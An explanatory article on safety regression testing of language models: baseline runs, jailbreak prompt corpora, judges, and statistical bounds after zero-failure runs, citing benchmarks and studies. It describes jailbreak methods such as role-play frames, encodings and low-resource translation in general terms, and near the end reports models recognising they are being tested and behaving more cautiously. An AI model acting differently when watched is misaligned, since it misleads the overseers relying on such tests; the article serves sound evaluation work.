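# Choosing a baseline run for safety regression tests and deciding when to expand a jailbreak prompt set

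## What is being compared: prompts, judges and baselines

In a safety regression test, a developer sends a language model a stored set of adversarial prompts and records how many elicit help that the model's safety rules forbid. After each change to the model, the developer sends the same prompts again and compares the results. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that a new version introduces into something that used to work. In safety testing, a regression is a real increase in the model's tendency to give forbidden help, rather than an increase in the count caused by chance or by a change in the test.

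The prompts are jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, takes its account of jailbreaks from a forthcoming update to the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. According to that update, jailbreaks can't be prevented completely, and the goal is to make them rarer and less damaging. If that is right, a developer learns little by testing whether a model is immune to jailbreaks. It is more useful to test whether a new version is more vulnerable than the old one, and a stored set of prompts can help with this.

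### From a harmful request to a failure rate

Each test starts with a harmful request, which is a plain statement of something the model should not help with. The tester places the request inside an attack template, a reusable wrapper such as a role-play frame or an encoding scheme. Templates that work in a similar way form an attack family. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, from the attack, which is the means of getting the model to produce it. One attack can serve many hazards. A set of jailbreak prompts therefore forms a grid, with requests down one side and templates along the other. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging jailbreaks, combines each of 60 malicious questions with 11 published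 attack methods to build 660 attacks.

A hypothetical developer with a smaller grid writes 40 harmful requests and puts each one into 10 attack templates. It stores the 400 prompts as its red-team corpus, the versioned set it runs against every new version of its model. Model A answers each prompt once and produces 0 failures. Months later, its successor, Model B, answers the same prompts once each under the same settings and produces 4 failures. The developer has to decide whether Model B is less safe.

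Whether a response in that story counts as a failure depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that labels each response as giving forbidden help or not. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons uses a language model as the judge and gives it the response together with the original request, without any jailbreak template. The template often disguises what the user wants, so the judge needs the original request to assess the response.

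Judges can disagree widely about the same responses. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 responses to jailbreak prompts, with the obvious refusals already removed, and ran existing judging methods on the same set. The method from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar caught 98.63% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 23.61% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. Another method, a filter for refusal phrases followed by the safety classifier Llama Guard, caught none of them, so a developer relying on it would have recorded zero failures when there were dozens. It still agreed with the human labels 77.88% of the time, because most of the 330 responses did not answer the harmful question.

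The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as safety failures. Readers can't interpret it without knowing the prompt set, the number of tries and the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time under a keyword rule, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% of the time under a model judge that assessed how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

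The number of tries matters about as much. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 gave forbidden help on none of the 50 plainly worded requests. When the researchers asked each one a hundred times, the model judge found at least one success for half of them.

The rate can also be calculated per request instead of per response. Nguyen and colleagues do this, counting a request as a success if any of the permitted tries works. Model B's 4 failures are 1% of its 400 attempts. If they fell on four different requests, then 10% of the 40 requests had at least one template that worked. Both figures are correct, but a developer who switches between them from one test to the next will see a tenfold change even if the model's behavior is the same. The rates for Models A and B are per attempt.

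All 400 prompts in the example are single messages, and a low attack success rate on single messages doesn't predict the rate over ten turns. Cisco (2026) tested models with single messages and with longer conversations, and found that the difference in attack success rate ranged from −34.74 to +55.25 percentage points across models.

### Three things called a baseline

In regression testing, the baseline run is an earlier run that the developer has stored. Model B's baseline run is Model A's run of 400 prompts. The developer keeps the prompts, judge and settings fixed and changes only the model, so that any difference in the counts can be attributed to the model or to chance.

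Much of the research literature uses "baseline" differently, to mean the same harmful requests sent to the same model without an attack. In JailMeter's results, for example, "Baseline" refers to the original malicious questions, sent directly. Comparing against this baseline measures how much the attack adds for one model at one time.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced this comparison as a headline metric, the Resilience Gap, with version 0.5 of the benchmark. For text models, MLCommons starts with 1,200 unmodified prompts from AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. A judge labels each response as violating or not, and the safety score is the share labeled non-violating. MLCommons then runs the same prompts through an attack generator, sends the results to the same model, and scores the responses with the same judge. The Resilience Gap is the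 difference between the two scores. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade.

Those figures are from a draft. MLCommons planned to release a full version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but that February it instead published version 0.7, the methodology paper by Maple and colleagues, which MLCommons (2026) said was not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues held back new scores because they had not yet measured how the judge's reliability varies across attack families, and thought that scores without that check could mislead. Version 0.5 therefore appears to be the latest version with published results. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, omits the systems' names, so an outsider cannot use it as a stored earlier run for any particular model.

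A Resilience Gap would be a poor substitute for a baseline run because it can narrow when a model gets worse. Suppose a model gives forbidden help on 2% of plain requests and 20% of attacked ones, a gap of 18 points, and its successor does so on 10% and 20%. The gap has narrowed to 10 points, but the successor is worse on plain requests and no better under attack. Anyone tracking the gap from version to version therefore needs both scores.

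The direct-request condition is still worth running beside the corpus because it can reveal attacks that work less well than a plain request. Under the model judge used by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna gave forbidden help on 24% of the plain requests but only 6% of those translated into low-resource languages. Huang and colleagues found that small models often scored as more resistant than large ones because they could not follow complicated attacks and gave incoherent or off-target replies. If Model B is better than Model A at following long instructions, it may fail on prompts that Model A could not follow, even if its willingness to refuse has not changed. Model B would be less safe for users either way, but the developer would look for a different fix.

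The third baseline is a model without its safeguards, which shows the most help a jailbreak could release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, uses this baseline in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme scores capability gain from zero to three, where three means that the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model with no safeguards. Because the rating describes how serious one jailbreak is, it cannot show whether a model has drifted between versions.

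Huang and colleagues use the same reference point to define a successful attack. A model without safety training would answer a malicious question as fully and directly as a harmless one, so they count an attack as successful only if the response is complete. In a regression test, the unsafeguarded model can serve as a positive control, meaning that the developer runs a model known to be unsafe to check that the test can detect failures. If that model also scores 0 out of 400, the test is faulty.

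### Clean runs and runs that only look clean

A clean run is a complete, valid run of the corpus in which the judge found no failures. The run must be complete and valid because software can also report zero failures for a run that is neither. Suppose 30 of Model A's 400 calls timed out or came back empty, and the script stored each as a blank response. A judge that looks for harmful content would find none in a blank, so the summary would report 0 failures in 400 prompts, although the developer had tested only 370.

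The same blanks can also bias the count in the opposite direction. The keyword rule that Nguyen and colleagues examined counts a response as a successful attack when it contains no refusal phrase, and a blank contains none. The rule would therefore count thirty dead connections as thirty jailbreaks. Both errors arise because the judges have no model response to assess.

Missing responses are unlikely to be a random sample. A refusal is usually a sentence or two, while a full answer to a harmful request may run to pages, so a time limit tends to cut off the responses in which the model was complying. Templates that ask for long or elaborately encoded output will lose more responses than the others. The 30 missing responses could therefore include a larger share of failures than the 370 that arrived.

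Developers can fix this by recording a third outcome, "invalid", beside "failure" and "no failure", and rerunning the invalid prompts until each has a real response. Some deployed systems block a dangerous prompt with a separate filter and return nothing. That blank response should count as "no failure", because the safeguard worked. To distinguish it from a network fault, the developer must save the status code or filter log for each call during the run. If a few prompts stay invalid after several attempts, the developer should report "0 failures in 394 valid responses, 6 invalid" and not count the run as clean.

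Even in a complete run, a count of zero failures depends on how failure is defined. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) announced that two leading models "did not fail once" against 1,500 assembled attacks each. It was counting universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so an attack that worked on half of them would not have counted. That definition is sensible for finding universal jailbreaks, but the invented developer counts every response individually, so its zero means that no response was judged a failure. Even then, 0 failures in 400 tries is compatible with a true failure rate somewhat under 1%.

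### Why the corpus has to stay the same and also has to change

A fixed prompt set is best for detecting change in a model. Model B's 4 failures can be compared with Model A's 0 because both models were tested on the same 400 prompts. Maple and colleagues warn that when the set of attacks changes between two tests, it becomes difficult to tell whether the system is more robust or the test is merely different.

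A fixed prompt set becomes less useful over time because new attack families appear and developers train and tune against the prompts it contains. Developers have to add prompts to find weaknesses they do not yet know about, but each addition makes the results less comparable with earlier runs.

Suppose the developer adds 100 prompts from a new attack family and Model B fails on 10 of them. Its failure rate rises from 1% (4 in 400) to 2.8% (14 in 500), although the model has not changed. Comparing the new rate with Model A's 0 in 400 could misleadingly suggest a serious regression, because Model A was not tested on the new prompts and might have failed on 15 of them. Adding prompts can also lower the rate. If the developer instead adds 400 easy prompts and Model B refuses them all, its rate falls to 0.5% (4 in 800).

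Maple and colleagues propose to limit the damage by having testers assign each prompt to exactly one category, defined by how the attack works. A new kind of attack gets a new category, and old prompts stay in theirs. The developer can then report each category separately and compare the old categories across versions even after the corpus has grown. This helps a good deal with category rates, but the overall rate, which managers and regulators usually ask for, still shifts with every addition.

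Because the developer left the corpus unchanged, it can compare 4 in 400 with 0 in 400, but neither figure measures how the model handles attacks invented after the developer wrote its ten templates.

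## What a run with no failures shows

Model A had no failures in 400 attempts, so its observed failure rate is zero. Its true rate, the share of failures over a very large number of similar attempts, could easily be higher. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts on average will usually have no failures in 400. A run with no failures can still rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the cutoff.

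### The upper bound after zero failures

Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the chance of a clean run of 400 would be about one in a billion, so the developer can dismiss that rate. Lower rates make a clean run more plausible. By convention, the developer dismisses every rate at which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the cutoff:

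p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 400, the result is 0.746%, so the developer can report with 95% confidence that Model A's failure rate on prompts like these is below about 0.75%.

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 2.996. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives a shortcut called the rule of three: after zero failures in n attempts, the upper bound is about 3/n. For 400 attempts that is 0.75%, almost the same as the exact figure.

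The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true rate. It isn't the probability that Model A's rate is below this particular bound, which would also depend on what the developer believed before the run. Statistical software may give a slightly different number because many packages return a two-sided interval, which for 0 of 400 ends at 0.92%. Either number is acceptable if the developer says which it is and uses the same kind every time.

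### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate will pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for corpora of various sizes. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of a run with no failures. That chance rises to 59.4% at a failure rate of 0.1% and to 94.9% at 0.01%. Model A's corpus is smaller, so a model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass it 67% of the time.

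Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but its central calculations are easy to check by hand. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The choice of failure rates is weaker, because developers publish few of them and Kaur had to assume values.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind, using a likelihood ratio. This compares the probability of the same result under two hypotheses: that the model fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u, or at an acceptable one, p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio is:

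[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the developer initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely for Model A. For 400 clean prompts, the ratio is 0.13, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 12%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.82 and the probability drops only to 45%, so the same clean run provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

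The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts must run without a failure to support each claim. The last three rows compare the stated rate with half that rate.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of this rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
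| The odds of this rate fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of this rate fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Model A's 400 prompts support only the first two claims in the table, and only at a rate of 1%. How strong a claim the developer needs depends on how harmful it would be to be wrong. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so the odds need to fall by a factor of 100. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, that takes more than 92,000 prompts.

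Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling. Even a run of that size with no failures can't halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should in that case stop enlarging the prompt set and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well.

### When a clean run outweighs one failure

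Kaur finds that with 520 prompts, a clean run and a run with one failure carry equally strong evidence when p_u is 0.133%. At lower rates the single failure is stronger evidence, by a factor of about 26 on a logarithmic scale when p_u is 0.01%. At higher rates the clean run is stronger, by a factor of 1.4 when p_u is 1%.

A model that failed 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a run with only one failure is evidence that the model is safer than that, though weaker evidence than a clean run. As Kaur notes, a single failure stops counting against the model once p_u passes twice the crossing rate, or 0.267% here. A failure therefore counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean run counts in its favor, only when p_u is between 0.133% and 0.267%. For a 400-prompt corpus, the range is roughly 0.17% to 0.35%.

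No number of clean runs can prove that the model is unable to give the forbidden help, but a single failure that the developer can reproduce proves that it can.

### Why 400 related prompts count as fewer

These calculations treat Model A's 400 prompts as independent, but the developer made them by combining 40 requests with 10 templates. If Model A has learned to recognize one of the templates, it may refuse all 40 prompts that use it, and the last 30 refusals add little evidence beyond the first 10.

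Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and if ρ is 1, all the prompts in a group pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

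Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of prompts. At ρ = 0.1, grouping the prompts by request (m = 10) gives a design effect of 1.9 and leaves about 211 effective prompts. Grouping by template (m = 40) gives a design effect of 4.9 and leaves about 82. The corpus has both groupings, so if both correlations are 0.1, about 69 effective prompts remain.

Kaur warns that putting these numbers into the zero-failure formula is only a heuristic. Doing so would raise the bound from 0.75% to 1.4% for 211 prompts or 3.6% for 82. But the design effect describes how correlation widens the spread of results, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for all 400 prompts next to one from a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial, in which each group has its own failure rate. At ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial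 gives a bound of about 1.1% when the prompts are grouped by request and 1.9% when they are grouped by template. Both are higher than the exact bound but lower than the heuristic's corresponding figures.

A developer can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because it has no failures to check for clustering. The developer has to estimate ρ from a run that had failures, or assume a pessimistic value and state it.

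### Which prompts the bound covers

The correction for related prompts matters when the developer wants to generalize to new requests or templates. If the developer only wants to know Model A's average failure rate on these same 400 prompts, the 0.75% bound applies without correction, as long as the model's responses vary randomly and independently from one call to the next.

Repeated sampling improves only this narrower result. If the developer asks each prompt ten times and sees no failures in 4,000 responses, the bound on the average rate for those 400 prompts falls to about 0.075%. The corpus still contains 40 requests and 10 templates, so the developer has learned almost nothing more about an eleventh template. If the settings make the model give the same answer every time, the extra 3,600 responses are copies and add no information. Repetition is still useful for judging the risk from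 attackers who retry, as the hundred-try experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed.

Kaur gives a real case in which prompts and responses are hard to separate. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Those figures put the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

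The developer also can't apply the bound to deployment without showing that the corpus resembles what users send. A model could refuse everything in the corpus, and so finish the run with no failures, but comply with every harmful request outside it.

Kaur tested that resemblance by comparing AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, and their designers never meant them to. The comparison doesn't measure how far they are from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The failure rate in deployment may well be lower than on the corpus, since most users aren't attacking the model, but it may be higher for someone who has found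 an attack that the corpus lacks.

### What a positive control adds

A run can also have zero failures because the test cannot detect them. Kaur's more general version of the likelihood ratio accounts for this by replacing the two failure rates with the rates at which the whole procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. If the judge is broken, both rates are zero and the ratio is exactly 1 however many prompts the developer runs, so a clean run is no evidence about whether the model is safe.

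The developer can measure the first of those rates with a positive control, by counting the failures the test records on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

The developer should check the control's results for each template. Suppose the unsafe model produces no failures on two of the ten templates, perhaps because their encoding is so garbled that no model can read it. Those 80 prompts could never have produced a failure, so Model A's clean run covers only 320 prompts, and the bound rises to 0.93%. A judge that misses failures also raises the bound. If people read the control's responses and find that the judge catches only three quarters of the real failures, the developer should divide the original bound of 0.75% by 0.75, which gives 1%.

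Even a good result on the control may be too optimistic, because the control would not reveal two possible problems. The model under test might give subtler forbidden answers that are harder for the judge to recognize, or it might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The second detection rate also matters, and a control can't provide it. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 corpus prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, five unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds less than one does when it breaks only 10%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends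 on the replies to earlier ones.

### A large clean result: FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report a clean result on a much larger scale. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, including role-play framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, most adapted from public sources. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500. They used 360 harmful requests as targets, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

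The attacks were tested in stages because trying every attack on every request would have cost too much. Each attack was first tried on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it was tried on 24 new ones. If it also worked on half of those, it was tried on all 72, and it had to work on 75% of them to count as a universal jailbreak.

The researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Grok and Gemini results act as a kind of positive control because they show that the attacks and the judge could detect universal jailbreaks where they existed. That makes the two zeros much more informative than they would be alone.

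From its runs with no jailbreaks, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. This lower bound uses the rule of three. With no jailbreaks to count, Timm and colleagues used 3.0 in the cost formula, the highest expected number compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. Random search also found no biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same $14,200 figure applies to them, although both models broke easily in other domains. The figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched and assumes an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, so an attacker with a better method might pay far less.

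The rule of three also applies to the attacks themselves. If a test of 1,000 random combinations finds no universal jailbreaks, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be up to about 300,000.

The judge adds some uncertainty because it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample of responses that people had labeled. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack recorded as working on 75% of requests would actually have worked on about 98%. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't change the ranking of the models, and with differences this large they are probably right. But they couldn't measure the miss rate on the strongest models. They checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, and after a second review found no real jailbreaks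 from which to calculate a miss rate.

The clean result covers only universal jailbreaks, so it does not rule out individual failures. When the researchers sent each request ten times without any attack, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 most technical cyber requests at least once.

All 1,500 attacks were static: the researchers fixed the wording before seeing any reply. They left out dynamic attacks, which revise a prompt based on the target's response and try again, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They also didn't test models acting as agents with tools. The lack of dynamic attacks matters most for the two models with clean results because, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, these attacks can be especially effective on robust models, where static ones tend to fail.

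Other testers have found that persistence can defeat safeguards. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, said his team had found jailbreaks in every frontier system it had examined, although some took hours. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI does not claim to have ruled this out, and its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the clean result "not a certificate of safety."

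### Newer methods for rare failures

After a run with no failures, the exact interval for the failure rate always starts at zero, so the developer can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails once in a million attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to raise the lower end of the interval for a single fixed prompt.

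A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact chance of that response. The possible responses form a tree far too large to search completely, so the method uses the model's internal activations to choose the branches most likely to lead to harmful text. When it reaches a harmful passage, it adds the probability of that branch to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true failure probability, because every branch in it is harmful and none is counted twice. If the method chooses branches poorly, the bound is lower and less useful, but still correct.

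In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful responses. At one setting, the exact interval for the probability of a harmful response was 0 to 4.9%. With the same budget, the new method proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million and produced examples of harmful responses, which a developer could use in training. The method did not lower the upper end of the interval, so it can show that a prompt with no failures in ordinary sampling is not perfectly safe, but it can't show that the prompt is safer than the exact interval suggests.

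The guarantee requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the search also requires its internal activations. A developer has both for its own model, but an outside tester using a commercial service usually doesn't. The method also assumes that once a response becomes harmful, no later text can make it harmless. That holds for the lists of forbidden words that Nazeri and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It may not hold for a judge that reads the whole response, because a later correction could change the verdict. But with a word list, the guarantee covers only whether the listed words appear, which is a crude measure of whether the response gives harmful help.

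Other researchers estimate rare failure rates with far fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. Importance sampling, for example, draws responses from an unsafe version of the model, where failures are common, and gives each response less weight the rarer it is in the real model than in the unsafe one. Nazeri and colleagues point out that such methods don't guarantee that their estimates are accurate. An estimate may still be more useful to a developer than a guaranteed lower bound of a few in 10 million, but it can't replace the 0.75% upper bound from Model A's clean run.

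## Choosing, checking and recording the baseline run

Model A's clean run puts its failure rate below about 0.75%, but another baseline may be better for judging Model B. A developer that has shipped several versions could use the last release, a fixed early release or the best run so far as its baseline. It could also set an absolute limit, such as failures in no more than 1% of responses.

### The last release and a fixed limit

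The last release is the obvious baseline because users have that model now, and the comparison shows whether an upgrade would make them less safe. That release is usually still running, so the developer can test it again under the current settings.

With this choice, small losses can add up undetected. Suppose the developer tolerates a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points per release, which is two extra failures in 400 prompts. If model A has no failures and each later release adds two, the sixth release after it fails on 12 of 400 prompts, or 3%. Every comparison passes because each model is only half a point worse than the one before.

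Using a fixed early release as the baseline would expose the decline, since the sixth successor is 3 points worse than Model A. But a hosting company may withdraw the early release, and even if it is still available, years of changes in capability make the difference hard to interpret.

The best run so far is the strictest baseline and the worst choice of the four. The lowest count in a long series is partly luck, and the standard can only get stricter over time. A version that refused almost everything would also set a record that no useful later version could match.

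An absolute limit doesn't drift, but it can't detect a decline in safety that stays within it. A model whose jailbreak success rate rises from 0% to 0.9% still passes a 1% limit. The limit also applies only to one corpus, judge and number of tries, so the developer has to reconsider it when any of those changes.

The last release and a fixed limit work well together because comparing with the last release catches a sudden loss, while the limit catches a slow one. With a 1% limit, the developer in the example would stop at the third release, which fails on 1.5% of prompts. The developer should set the limit before seeing the new model's results, and set a lower one for harms where a single failure would be very serious.

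Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the previous release, Claude Opus 4.8, as its main baseline, describing it as "our most recent model in its class." On harmful requests in seven languages, sent without a system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 97.46% to 96.34%. This 1.12-point drop is several times the stated margins of error, and it raised the failure rate by about 44%, from 2.54% to 3.66%. Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable overall but acknowledges that the new rate is slightly lower. It attributes the gap mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail.

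That decision may be reasonable, especially as refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.35% to 0.09%. But three losses of that size would total more than 3 points, and outsiders would struggle to add them up across system cards. Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated its evaluations. A developer that can still run an early release should therefore occasionally run the current test on it, even if the last release is its main baseline.

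### Why a clean run can be a bad baseline

Suppose Model A's true failure rate is 0.25% per response. A run of 400 prompts then produces one failure on average, but the chance of a run with no failures is 0.9975^400, or 37%. If the developer makes such a run the baseline, 63% of reruns of the unchanged model will show at least one failure and look like a decline.

The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail. If two prompts each fail half the time and the other 398 never do, the average is still one failure per run, but only 25% of runs are clean. Three out of four reruns would then look worse than a clean baseline.

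The problem gets worse if the developer picks a baseline after seeing several results. At a failure rate of 0.25%, five runs will include at least one with no failures 90% of the time. A team that reruns the corpus until it sees no failures will usually get that result, but the result will depend more on the number of reruns than on the model.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but setting it to zero doesn't remove this variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open-weight models and sorted the responses into refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests received different labels across five runs, depending on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text all five times for only 17.6% of the requests. Larsen thinks the likely cause is small rounding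 differences when graphics chips process many requests together. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding rather than safety, reports a similar problem. When the same model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, 113 changed between pass and fail.

Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen's judge gave mixed labels for 5.8% of the Qwen requests that had five identical responses. The judge's temperature had been left at the provider's default of 1.0.

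A better baseline pools several runs of the unchanged model. The developer decides on the number in advance, say five, and includes every valid run. Suppose Model A's runs produce 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1 failures. The baseline is then 4 failures in 2,000 responses, a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.46%. The single clean run had a higher upper bound, 0.75%, even though the pooled result includes failures. Repeated sampling narrows the range only for these 400 prompts.

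The separate counts are also worth reporting because they show how much an unchanged model varies. If all four failures come from the same prompt, the developer has found a specific weakness to investigate before testing Model B.

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Those numbers are for finding the most common label for each prompt, but a regression test should count every failure. If a model refuses four times and gives forbidden help once, the majority label is "refusal" and the failure is not counted. The study, by a single author, covers models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answering direct requests, so the flip rates may not apply to larger models or to jailbreaks.

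### Checks before accepting the run

A run can enter the pool only if every prompt has a valid response and the positive control fails the test. Three further checks cover harmless requests, the judge's labels and signs that the model recognized the test.

The check on harmless requests is needed because a model can avoid every failure by refusing everything in a particular format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Both sets went to four small open-weight models, first as plain text and then inside an attack template that replaced letters with look-alike characters. The models refused between 91% and 99% of the disguised harmful requests, so they looked almost equally safe on that measure.

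Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each refused about nine in ten harmful requests and one in ten harmless ones in plain text. When the requests were disguised, Llama refused 99% of both kinds, while Qwen refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests stayed high under attack, but the model no longer distinguished them from harmless requests.

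Zhang and colleagues also put the harmless requests into the template without changing any letters. Llama refused 83% of them, so the template alone caused most of the problem. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as in plain text. The developer should therefore put its harmless requests through the same templates as the harmful ones. For Model A, that means writing 40 harmless counterparts and putting each into all 10 templates, which makes 400 more prompts.

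Without this check, a developer can mistake an improvement for a loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues followed the model Tülu 3 through three stages of training. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Its refusal rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling the two apart. If Model A refuses most of the harmless counterparts and Model B answers them, Model B's 4 failures may be a side effect of a real improvement. They are still failures, but they would be a poor reason to go back to Model A.

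The next check is a human audit of the judge's labels. In a clean run every label is "no failure", so reviewers have to read responses that the judge passed. A small random sample isn't enough when the expected number of failures is close to zero. If reviewers read 100 of Model A's 400 responses and find no missed failures, as many as 10 could remain among the other 300. Most refusals are short, so reviewers can read all 400.

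With 2,000 pooled responses, reviewers can start with those that aren't plain refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two model judges agreed closely about refusals of harmless requests but much less about harmful compliance. They disagreed mostly over answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning. Larsen's two judges differed in the same area. On 35,005 responses, the first found 1,955 cases of full compliance and the second found 2,915. The second classified 940 responses as full compliance that the first classified as refusals, while the reverse happened six times. Nobody labeled these responses by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

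Reviewers should also read some responses scored as plain refusals, because the judge can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the disguised text. They list twelve defects in their own tests, six of which made the models look safer than they were. They write that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default." Such defects can go unnoticed because few developers look for a bug when the result is good.

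### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. It matters for a baseline because a model that behaves more cautiously in tests will fail less often on the corpus than with real users.

Some models' written reasoning includes remarks about being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of open-weight reasoning models' responses on safety benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark.

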